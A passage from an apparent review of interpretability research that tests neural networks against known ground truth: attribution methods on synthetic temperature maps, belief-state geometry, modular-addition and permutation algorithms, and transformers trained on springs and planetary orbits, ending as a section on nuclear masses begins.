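Attribution methods assign each input a share of the network's output but, unlike circuit-finding methods, don't describe how the network computes it. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) introduces a task in which the true shares can be calculated.

Their inputs are a million synthetic maps of sea surface temperature. Each map has 458 grid points, and each value is the departure from the normal temperature for the season. The values are random, but neighbouring points are correlated as in real observations. The output is a sum of separate functions, one per grid point:

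F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each function Cᵢ is piecewise linear and passes through the origin. The contribution of point i, relative to a map with normal temperatures everywhere, is therefore exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). The researchers trained a network on 900,000 maps and tested it on the rest, where it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

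They then correlated each method's map of contributions with the true map. The plain gradient had an average correlation of almost zero. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a point became slightly warmer, not how much the point contributed to the output. If the slope at a point is positive, the gradient is positive whether the water is warm or cold, but the contribution is positive when the water is warm and negative when it is cold. Warm and cold departures are equally common, so the gradient and the contribution have the same sign only about half the time.

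Four methods reached a correlation of about 0.8:

- Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled.
- Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the change in the output.
- One version of layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed.

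The four successes aren't independent, because the first and last methods are mathematically equivalent for this type of network. The methods can also fail in different ways. Suppose a point's function has slope 1 up to a temperature departure of 1 degree and slope 3 above that. At 2 degrees, the true contribution is 1 + 3 = 4. Input times gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6, while integrated gradients uses the average slope of 2 and correctly gives 2 × 2 = 4.

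Another version of relevance propagation counts only positive signals and gives every contribution the same sign as the prediction. It mixed up positive and negative contributions throughout the test set. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction when the Atlantic was lowering it. It did not mix up the signs when applied to a linear model.

The best methods stopped at 0.8 because of errors in what the network had learned. For any function that is a sum of separate terms, occlusion and integrated gradients give the exact contributions, apart from small numerical errors, so both would have scored 1 if the network had learned F perfectly. Neighbouring points usually have similar temperatures, so a network can still predict well when it assigns to one point an effect that belongs to both.

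The linear regression illustrates the same problem. Input times gradient gives the exact contributions within a linear model, yet its average correlation with the truth was only about 0.55. Mamalakis and colleagues made the data set unrealistically large so that the network would approximate F closely, and warned that some discrepancy would remain. Evidently, a network can explain 99% of the variance even though its inputs contribute to its output rather differently than they contribute to F.

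*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), a follow-up, used a convolutional network, the usual type for images. The network was trained to classify pictures by whether circular or square frames covered more of the area, so pixels in circles count towards one answer and pixels in squares towards the other. Some methods again did not distinguish positive from negative contributions, and others ignored any input equal to zero. Methods that multiply by the input always have the second problem.

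*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a task closer to physics: Lorenz-63, a chaotic model of convection with three variables, whose equations give the exact sensitivities at every point. Here too, the families of methods differed most sharply on sign. The paper also emphasises that every attribution depends on its baseline. A warm patch of ocean can raise a prediction relative to a normal year and lower it relative to an even warmer one, so even a calculable contribution is correct only for a stated baseline.

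### Geometry predicted by a theory of prediction

A theory can also predict what a network should represent internally. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can assign a probability to each possible state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

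One example is a sequence that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Suppose an observer does not know where in the pattern the sequence is and then sees a 1. This is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, which is half as likely. The next bit is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the observer then sees another 1, it must be the random bit, so the next bit will be 0.

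In general, if η is the current belief written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x and moving from each state to each other state, the updated belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying this rule to every possible sequence gives a set of points, and their arrangement is the geometry that the theory predicts. For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, the points form an intricate fractal inside a triangle.

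Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the belief states, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, also appeared in data left out of the fit, and collapsed to a single point when they shuffled the belief states.

Mess3 is not the strongest test, because differences between its belief states closely follow differences in the probabilities of the next token, which the network is trained to predict anyway. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

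The network gave these states distinct representations. Distances between the representations matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full geometry, which appeared only in the concatenated activations of all layers. This is consistent with the theory, because the last layer only has to carry information relevant to the next token.

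The theory doesn't require the geometry to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with weights set by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so a failed linear probe would not have shown that the network lacked them. They also acknowledge that they tested only what the network represents, not whether it updates its beliefs by the rule above.

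An attention layer processes earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't apply the belief-update rule one token at a time. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) modifies the update equations to account for this and predicts the attention patterns and intermediate geometry of single-layer transformers in detail. This geometry differs from that of the ideal belief states, and a researcher who compared the network only with the ideal theory would have counted the difference as an error. Other follow-ups found belief-state geometry in recurrent networks, which read one token at a time.

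All of this work uses small processes. Those in the original study have three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. For natural language, the belief state would have more dimensions than the network, so the network could represent it only in a compressed form, which the theory doesn't yet specify.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers often train small networks to add numbers modulo a prime p, because the task is simple and the learned embeddings are easy to read. When a researcher plots the embeddings along suitable directions, the numbers lie on a circle.

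In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the four steps by which a one-layer transformer uses such circles to add modulo 113.

1. The embedding places the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. It stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The network combines the two angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching identity for the sine.
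3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer.
4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds the scores.

The last step is needed because a single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With p = 113 and k = 1, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Adding a second circle with k = 15 lowers the best wrong answer's average score to 0.914, because answers close together on one circle are further apart on the other. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

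In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and described another that starts from the same circles. The second algorithm averages the two embeddings to get the midpoint between their points on the circle. Kitouni and colleagues, who use it to introduce their work on nuclei, picture the disc as cut into slices, each labelled with an answer, so the network only has to find the slice that contains the midpoint.

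The reason this works is that

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the sines follow the same pattern. The midpoint's direction therefore depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre on a − b. Take p = 7 and the pairs that sum to 6. The midpoint for 3 + 3 lies on the circle itself, the one for 2 + 4 lies 0.62 of the way out from the centre, and those for 1 + 5 and 0 + 6 lie 0.22 and 0.90 of the way out on the opposite side. All four lie on one line through the centre, so the network must give the same label to opposite slices. It can do this by taking absolute values, which ignore the side.

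In the clock algorithm, the score of the correct answer doesn't depend on a − b, but in the pizza algorithm it shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 5 are, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The network has to rely on other circles for those pairs.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those whose attention was fixed to weigh both inputs equally tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one to the other. Some networks ran several copies of both in parallel.

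A circle in the embeddings is therefore compatible with at least two algorithms. A researcher who expected the clock algorithm and stopped after finding the circle would have been wrong about some of these networks.

### A dispute about permutations

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The permutations of five objects form another group, with 120 members. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two members of a group and proposed that a generalised version of the clock algorithm describes all of these networks.

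Chughtai and colleagues' account uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each member a of the group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), as in the clock. They supported this account by comparing the network's weights, activations and output scores with these formulas, and by removing parts of the computation.

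Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They studied networks trained to combine permutations of five and six objects, and argued that these networks sort permutations into families called cosets instead of multiplying matrices. For example, all permutations that send object 1 to position 3 form a coset. If b sends object 1 to position 3, and a sends whatever is in position 3 to position 5, then applying b and then a sends object 1 to position 5. With five objects, this reduces the possible answers from 120 to 24, and a few more such facts leave only one.

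The same evidence could support both accounts. Suppose a network gives each candidate c one point for every object that c sends to the same place as ab. Only the correct answer gets all five points. The trace of a permutation's five-by-five matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, so the trace for abc⁻¹ equals c's score. In the simplest four-dimensional representation, the trace is one less. Output scores that match the traces therefore can't show that the network multiplied any matrices. Deciding between the accounts requires evidence about the intermediate steps.

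Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two explanations in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure in the networks that neither explanation had described, and turned their own explanation into a mathematical proof about each network's accuracy. For permutations of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and took a third of the time needed to check every input. They couldn't get a meaningful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

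### Whether there is one correct explanation

Better evidence could at least narrow down the possibilities in the disputes above. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria would pick out a single explanation even with complete evidence. They trained networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed and checked.

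One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, and then for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of more than 500 readings each. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network whose response to interventions matched each algorithm. Several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in several places.

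XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing on more of them wouldn't shorten the list. The result also affects how to read a benchmark like InterpBench, where "the correct explanation" means the circuit that researchers trained the network to contain. A method that returns a different circuit scores lower, even if its circuit passes the same causal tests. The second penalty in training reduces this risk by making components outside that circuit irrelevant, at least when researchers swap activations. The problem is smaller for the temperature maps, because the contributions are unique once the function and the baseline are fixed.

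Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that uniqueness may not matter. An explanation that correctly predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to changes is useful even if other explanations do equally well. This standard is reasonable for controlling a network but less satisfactory for learning physics from one, since two incompatible accounts of the same network could lead to different theories.

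Another reply is that tiny networks exaggerate the problem, because an XOR network has so few inputs that many descriptions fit by accident, and a harder task would eliminate most of them. But larger networks also have more redundant pathways and more places to look, so it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

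A third option is to test explanations more strictly. The clock and the pizza both account for the circle, but they differ in how the scores depend on a − b, and measuring that dependence is enough to decide between them for most networks. The proofs by Wu and colleagues set a stricter standard, because a vague or incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee or none. Both approaches can rule out explanations that pass the usual tests, though neither ensures that only one remains.

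## Networks trained on simulated physical laws

When a network is trained on simulated motion, researchers know the exact law behind the data, but they have not built a known mechanism into the network. They therefore compare what the network computes with the quantities and methods in physics textbooks. Planetary motion is the most contested case. Researchers had some of the same difficulties in two earlier studies, of pendulums and springs.

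### Physical parameters in a narrow layer

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2018) introduces SciNet, a network based on a simple picture of how physicists work. In this picture, a physicist condenses observations into a few numbers, such as a speed and a starting position, and then answers questions from those numbers alone. SciNet's encoder turns observations into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer. Its decoder receives only these numbers and a question, and has to produce the answer, so a researcher has only a few numbers to interpret.

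One SciNet experiment used a simulated damped pendulum with the equation mẍ = −κx − bẋ. The spring constant κ mostly determines the frequency, and b determines how quickly the swings die away. The simulations varied κ and b independently and kept the mass, amplitude and phase fixed. SciNet received 50 positions from the first five seconds and had to predict the position at a chosen time within ten seconds. Its typical error was below 2% of the amplitude. Of the three neurons in the middle layer, one was almost a linear function of b, one was almost a linear function of κ, and the third stayed nearly constant.

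The network clearly encoded the two parameters, but any two numbers that determine κ and b would have worked equally well for prediction. It separated the parameters because the training penalised statistical dependence between the neurons and the simulations varied the two parameters independently. Iten and colleagues say that their results assume such uncorrelated sampling. In a follow-up paper, *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (2020), Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues warn that a representation obtained this way can reflect biases in data collection. They give the example of a particle with mass m and charge q. The numbers m + q and m − q carry the same information as m and q, but answering a question about the mass alone then requires both numbers. They instead train several decoders on different questions and penalise the amount of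 information each one receives.

In another example, a free particle strikes a particle that rotates on a rod. SciNet receives observations of both before the collision, and the question, which asks for the rotating particle's later position, includes the free particle's path afterwards. The middle layer has a single neuron, which learned to store the total angular momentum. This match is less impressive than it looks, because any network that predicts accurately through one neuron must store some version of that quantity. Given the free particle's later path, the rotating particle's position depends on the earlier observations only through the total angular momentum.

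SciNet also received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and had to predict them for the following weeks. Iten and colleagues required the numbers in its middle layer to change by a fixed amount each week. In their simulation, which assumes circular orbits, the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun change this way, but the angle of Mars as seen from Earth does not. The network stored linear combinations of the Sun-centred angles. An Earth-centred description fits the same observations, so requiring a fixed weekly change determined which description the network learned.

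### Which method a transformer uses for a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried to identify how a network calculates its predictions. They trained 25 small transformers on the motion of a mass on a spring, which obeys ẍ + 2γẋ + ω²x = 0, where γ is the damping and ω the frequency. With position x and velocity v combined into a state s = (x, v), the equation becomes ds/dt = As, where A is a two-by-two matrix containing ω and γ. Each network receives a series of states separated by a time Δt and predicts the next one. It never receives ω or Δt, so it has to infer what it needs from the series.

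The researchers considered three numerical methods:

- A linear multistep method combines several past states with their rates of change, and needs the matrix AΔt.
- A Taylor expansion adds up a limited number of terms of the form (AΔt)ʲ/j! applied to the last state, and needs powers of AΔt.
- The matrix exponential method multiplies the last state by e^(AΔt), the sum of the whole infinite series, and is exact.

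Each of the three methods requires its own intermediate quantity, and the researchers looked for all three. For each one, they checked whether a probe could read it, whether networks that encoded it better also predicted better, and how much of the variation in the activations it explained. They also replaced a layer's activations with ones computed from the quantity alone and checked whether the network still predicted better than guessing. The table gives the scores for an undamped spring.

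| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential did best on every test. The researchers also replaced the networks' activations with ones computed for a different Δt, and the networks then made predictions suited to the new Δt. This is strong evidence that the networks use something close to e^(AΔt).

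A probe can easily find a method that a network doesn't use, as the scores of the other two methods show. Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone and found that the other two quantities scored about as well on these activations as on the real networks. The three quantities are closely related. Without damping, for example, (AΔt)³ is AΔt multiplied by −(ωΔt)². It is also doubtful that the networks used a short Taylor expansion, because the training data include steps as long as a full period, and a short series is inaccurate over such long steps. Over half a period, the state should simply change sign, but a series that stops at the third power multiplies the position by about −3.9 if the mass starts at rest.

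For the undamped spring, multiplying by e^(AΔt) gives the textbook solution for one time step, because the matrix's entries are cos(ωΔt), sin(ωΔt)/ω and −ω sin(ωΔt). The paper's contrast between numerical methods and the analytical solution a human physicist would use therefore doesn't apply in this case. The rule xₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ωΔt)xₙ − xₙ₋₁ is also exact, and it doesn't use velocities. It too needs cos(ωΔt), so part of the evidence for the matrix exponential would also fit this rule. The researchers say their experiments don't rule out other methods alongside the matrix exponential.

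With damping, the results were much weaker. The best probe score for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and all three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The researchers used much shorter time steps for these data, so approximate methods would also have been accurate. They suggest that the networks may have used a method other than the three candidates. However, a network trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict springs damped too strongly to oscillate. It had evidently learned something general about damped motion that the three candidates did not capture.

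### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits and could predict where planets would be long before Newton explained the orbits as the effect of a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's mechanics.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, using orbit shapes like those of known planets around other stars. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observed positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. The coordinates range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, much as a language model treats words. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to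 predict the next token, using the resulting 20 billion tokens.

The training succeeded by the usual standard of predictive accuracy. The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. A network with an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics should generalise according to the Newtonian state (the masses and the relative positions and velocities). They did not look for physical quantities inside the network because, they argue, if a probe can read several different descriptions of the state from the same activations, it can't show which one the network uses.

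Their test is easiest to understand when there are only finitely many states, as in a board game. Let φ(x) be the state that an input x leads to. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (train it further) on a small set D of labelled inputs. They then record its predictions m_D(x) for other inputs, and repeat the procedure with many sets of random labels. This gives two scores:

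R-IB = P(m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ))

R-IB measures whether the network respects state, which means making the same prediction for two inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes state, which means sometimes making different predictions for inputs in different states. Both are necessary, because a network that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Two different states receive the same random label half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

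A transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello almost always predicted legal moves, but its R-IB was only 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. It was worst at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that it relied only on the information it needed to find legal moves, not on the whole board.

The Othello results also give a reason for caution about the scores. An untrained transformer had about the same R-IB (0.71) as the pre-trained one and a higher D-IB (0.84). Yet after both were fine-tuned to predict which colour had more pieces, the pre-trained transformer was 96% accurate and the other 75%. Higher scores did go with better performance on such tasks across models, but pre-training can evidently teach a network useful things about the state without raising its scores.

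For planets, positions and velocities vary continuously, so two inputs almost never share exactly the same state. The general version of the probe therefore measures how well the network's prediction for one input can be predicted from its prediction for another:

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))]

Here h is a permitted way of converting one prediction into the other, ℓ measures the error, and E_D is the average over the small data sets. In the orbital experiment, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so I is high when the network makes similar predictions for the two inputs on every data set.

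How similar the predictions should be depends on the states. The researchers calculate this with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and fits each small data set with a function of it. If I* is the same measure for the oracle, the network's inductive bias is

IB(s₁, s₂) = E[I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) | s₁ ≤ I*(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ≤ s₂].

The researchers group pairs of inputs by how similar the oracle's predictions are, then average the network's similarity within each group. If the network generalises like the oracle, a plot of the network's average similarity against the oracle's similarity follows the diagonal.

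Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the Newtonian state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The fine-tuned networks often made nearly the same prediction for orbits in very different states, and made different predictions for orbits in almost identical states. The result barely changed when the researchers trained a new network on two-body systems with comparable masses. It was still poor when they gave this network two labelled points from every test trajectory.

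### Force laws recovered from the network

The researchers then tested the network on gravitational force. Newton's law gives its size as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the force vectors at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two points from each of 1,000 test systems. They ran a symbolic regression on its predictions for the test systems, with the true masses and distances as the variables. They repeated the regression on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, calling each sample a galaxy.

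| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the five equations the search found resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. As a control, the researchers used an oracle that bases each prediction on the two training points with the most similar true states. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

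Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is weaker evidence for this than for the claim that the network failed to follow Newton's law. All five samples come from one set of test systems, and a search that finds no simple pattern in the predictions could easily return a different formula each time. The oracle control doesn't rule this out, because it only shows what the search does with good predictions.

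The task is also difficult because the force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit around a heavy star hardly depends on that mass. The positions alone therefore reveal almost nothing about one of the factors in the law. The two labelled points from each test system help, since only the distance changes within a system. The run with two comparable masses addresses the problem better, because the motion of both bodies reveals their masses. In that run, the search returned F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which is simpler but still wrong. As the researchers note, a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in has recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, so neural networks don't inevitably fail at this.

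### How the training represented space

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of this failure, beginning with the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Neighbouring bins are 0.014 AU apart, but their embeddings are initially as unrelated as those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

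The researchers used a linear probe to read each bin's position from its embedding in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using these positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

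The low R² shows that the embeddings are a poor starting point for calculating distances, but it doesn't rule out later layers calculating them accurately. Liu and colleagues go further and call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network can't calculate a gravitational force without accurate distances. Yet they concede that the network might store the map nonlinearly, and a network that predicts positions so accurately must recover them in some form before it produces its output.

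To find out when a good map emerges, the researchers trained small transformers on sine waves in one dimension. They varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

The left side is the share of variation in position that a linear probe fails to recover. Halving the number of bins multiplies it by 2^(−1.33), or about 0.4. With 6,400 tokens, for example, the formula gives 1 − R² ≈ 0.22 for 1,024 bins and about 0.09 for 512, so R² rises from 0.78 to 0.91. The same improvement from more data would take about 2.2 times as many tokens. Larger embeddings helped only up to about eight dimensions.

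The formula doesn't extend to the original orbital network. The fit covers 64 to 1,024 bins and at most about 100,000 tokens. For the orbital network's 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would predict a 1 − R² of around 10⁻⁷, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues also trained networks with 7,000 bins on up to 100 million tokens of sine-wave data, and found that progress slowed markedly as the data grew. Reducing the bins to 128 still improved the map greatly. This is direct evidence that fewer bins help at a larger scale, but the formula doesn't explain why the orbital network's map was so poor after so much data.

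Fewer bins also make predictions coarser, so the researchers first removed the bins. Their network receives coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions have similar inputs from the start. It learns to minimise the squared error of its predicted next position.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a network predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of its next input. With continuous coordinates, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Bins limit this growth by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

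The second change was to add random noise to the positions the network sees during training, but not to the position it has to predict:

L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the network, each ε is a random vector and σ sets the amount of noise. The network learns to predict well from slightly wrong positions, as it must when it uses its own predictions as input. A moderate amount of noise (σ = 0.1) worked best. With noise, continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins for every amount of training data. Without it, they could lose to bins when the data set was large, which is consistent with the earlier finding.

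### Kepler's laws and Newton's law

These two changes improved the predictions, but they didn't produce an accurate representation of the force. The third change was to shorten the context, meaning the number of past positions the network can use. The reason for this comes from Newton's law. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GMΔt² r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the Sun and M is the Sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third is the pull of gravity. The last two positions are enough, so the researchers reduced the context from 100 positions to two.

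The networks were tested on simulated orbits of a single planet, with the same value of GM throughout. Linear probes were used to look for quantities that describe the force and quantities that describe the ellipse, namely the lengths of its axes and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the Sun. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer.

| Context | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
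|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The scores changed gradually from one pattern to the other with intermediate contexts. A score of 0.9 leaves about 100 times as much of the variation unexplained as a score of 0.999, but it does not mean that the quantity is absent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network learned a Newtonian model and the long-context network a Keplerian one. In Kepler's description, the planet's distance from the Sun is

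r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos θ),

where a is half the length of the ellipse, e measures how elongated it is, and θ is the planet's angle from its closest approach. Together with Kepler's rule that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, this is enough to continue an orbit without ever calculating a force. For one planet and a fixed Sun, Newton's law leads to the same orbit.

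Both descriptions are therefore correct for these data. A researcher who had looked only for the force would have counted the long-context network as a failure, although it represented the quantities of another correct theory almost perfectly. Because the choice of target can determine the result, a researcher testing a network against known physics has to check which of the known descriptions it matches.

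The long-context network also made better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its resistance to noise, since an ellipse fitted to many positions is less affected by an error in any one of them. The better predictor in their experiment therefore used Kepler's description, and they obtained Newton's by giving the network less information. They present the short context as a general assumption that nature follows local rules. This assumes much less than building in gravity would, but someone who did not already know that the law involves acceleration would have had less reason to choose exactly two positions.

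The short context also makes the match less surprising, as with SciNet's single neuron. A network that is given only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to account for the acceleration somehow. The probe also shows that the force can be read out linearly from the network, but not that the network uses this representation. Showing that would require an intervention like the one Kantamneni and colleagues performed in their study of springs.

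The original orbital data could not have favoured Newton's description either. Vafa and colleagues left out the attraction between planets and generated the trajectories by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, so every planet in the training data followed a fixed ellipse. To tell the two descriptions apart by their predictions, researchers would need cases where a simple ellipse fails, such as two heavy planets that disturb each other. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network would work in radically new situations, but they did not test this. The multi-planet systems in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) wouldn't settle the matter, because they are also built from independent orbits.

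### Behaviour on new tasks and variables inside the network

Vafa and colleagues tested how a transformer behaves after fine-tuning on new tasks, and deliberately avoided claims about its internal variables. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe that earlier study as showing that gravitational forces fail to emerge in the transformer's internal representations. They tested internal variables themselves, but mostly in different networks, with simpler data and a different form of input, and did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and both indicate that accurate prediction of orbits doesn't by itself produce a Newtonian model.

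The original network may have contained more physics than its behaviour after fine-tuning revealed. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can damage what a network has learned, because it changes weights throughout the network. The paper repeats the orbital experiment and compares a fine-tuned network with a probe that leaves the network unchanged. On 50 tests outside the training distribution, the probe's force estimates had a correlation above 0.85 with the true forces and an average error below 30%. The fine-tuned network's average error rose to between 50% and 150%.

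If this is right, the poor force predictions are partly due to the test. The original conclusion about behaviour would still matter, since fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a network to a new task. The probe result suggests that the network carried useful information about the force, but an average error of around 25% is too large to show that it had learned Newton's law.

The choice between Kepler and Newton complicates the inductive bias probe as well. For a single planet with a known GM, position and velocity determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and vice versa. Both descriptions therefore distinguish exactly the same states, so R-IB and D-IB could not separate the two descriptions. The version for continuous states can, because its tasks are linear functions of Newton's variables but generally not of Kepler's. A network that generalised smoothly in Kepler's variables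 could thus score below the oracle despite having a complete description of the orbit.

Vafa and colleagues interpret the network's low scores as evidence that it learned heuristics that work only for particular tasks. They may well be right, especially given its poor force predictions. But their method lets researchers choose the oracle's state and functions, so researchers could repeat the test with an oracle based on the shape of the ellipse and the planet's position on it. A much higher score would suggest that the network had learned Kepler's description, while another low score would strengthen the case for heuristics.

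## Networks trained on measured nuclear masses

Physicists have measured the masses of more than two thousand atomic nuclei, whereas researchers who simulate orbits or springs generate their data from a chosen law. The best short formula for nuclear masses reproduces the measurements closely but not exactly, so a network that disagrees with the formula is not necessarily wrong.

The mass of a nucleus determines its binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull it apart into separate protons and neutrons. For Z protons and N neutrons,

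E_B = Zm_p + Nm_n − M(Z, N),

where m_p, m_n and M are the masses of a proton, a neutron and the nucleus, all expressed as energies. The usual unit is the megaelectronvolt (MeV), and a typical nucleus has about 8 MeV of binding energy per particle.

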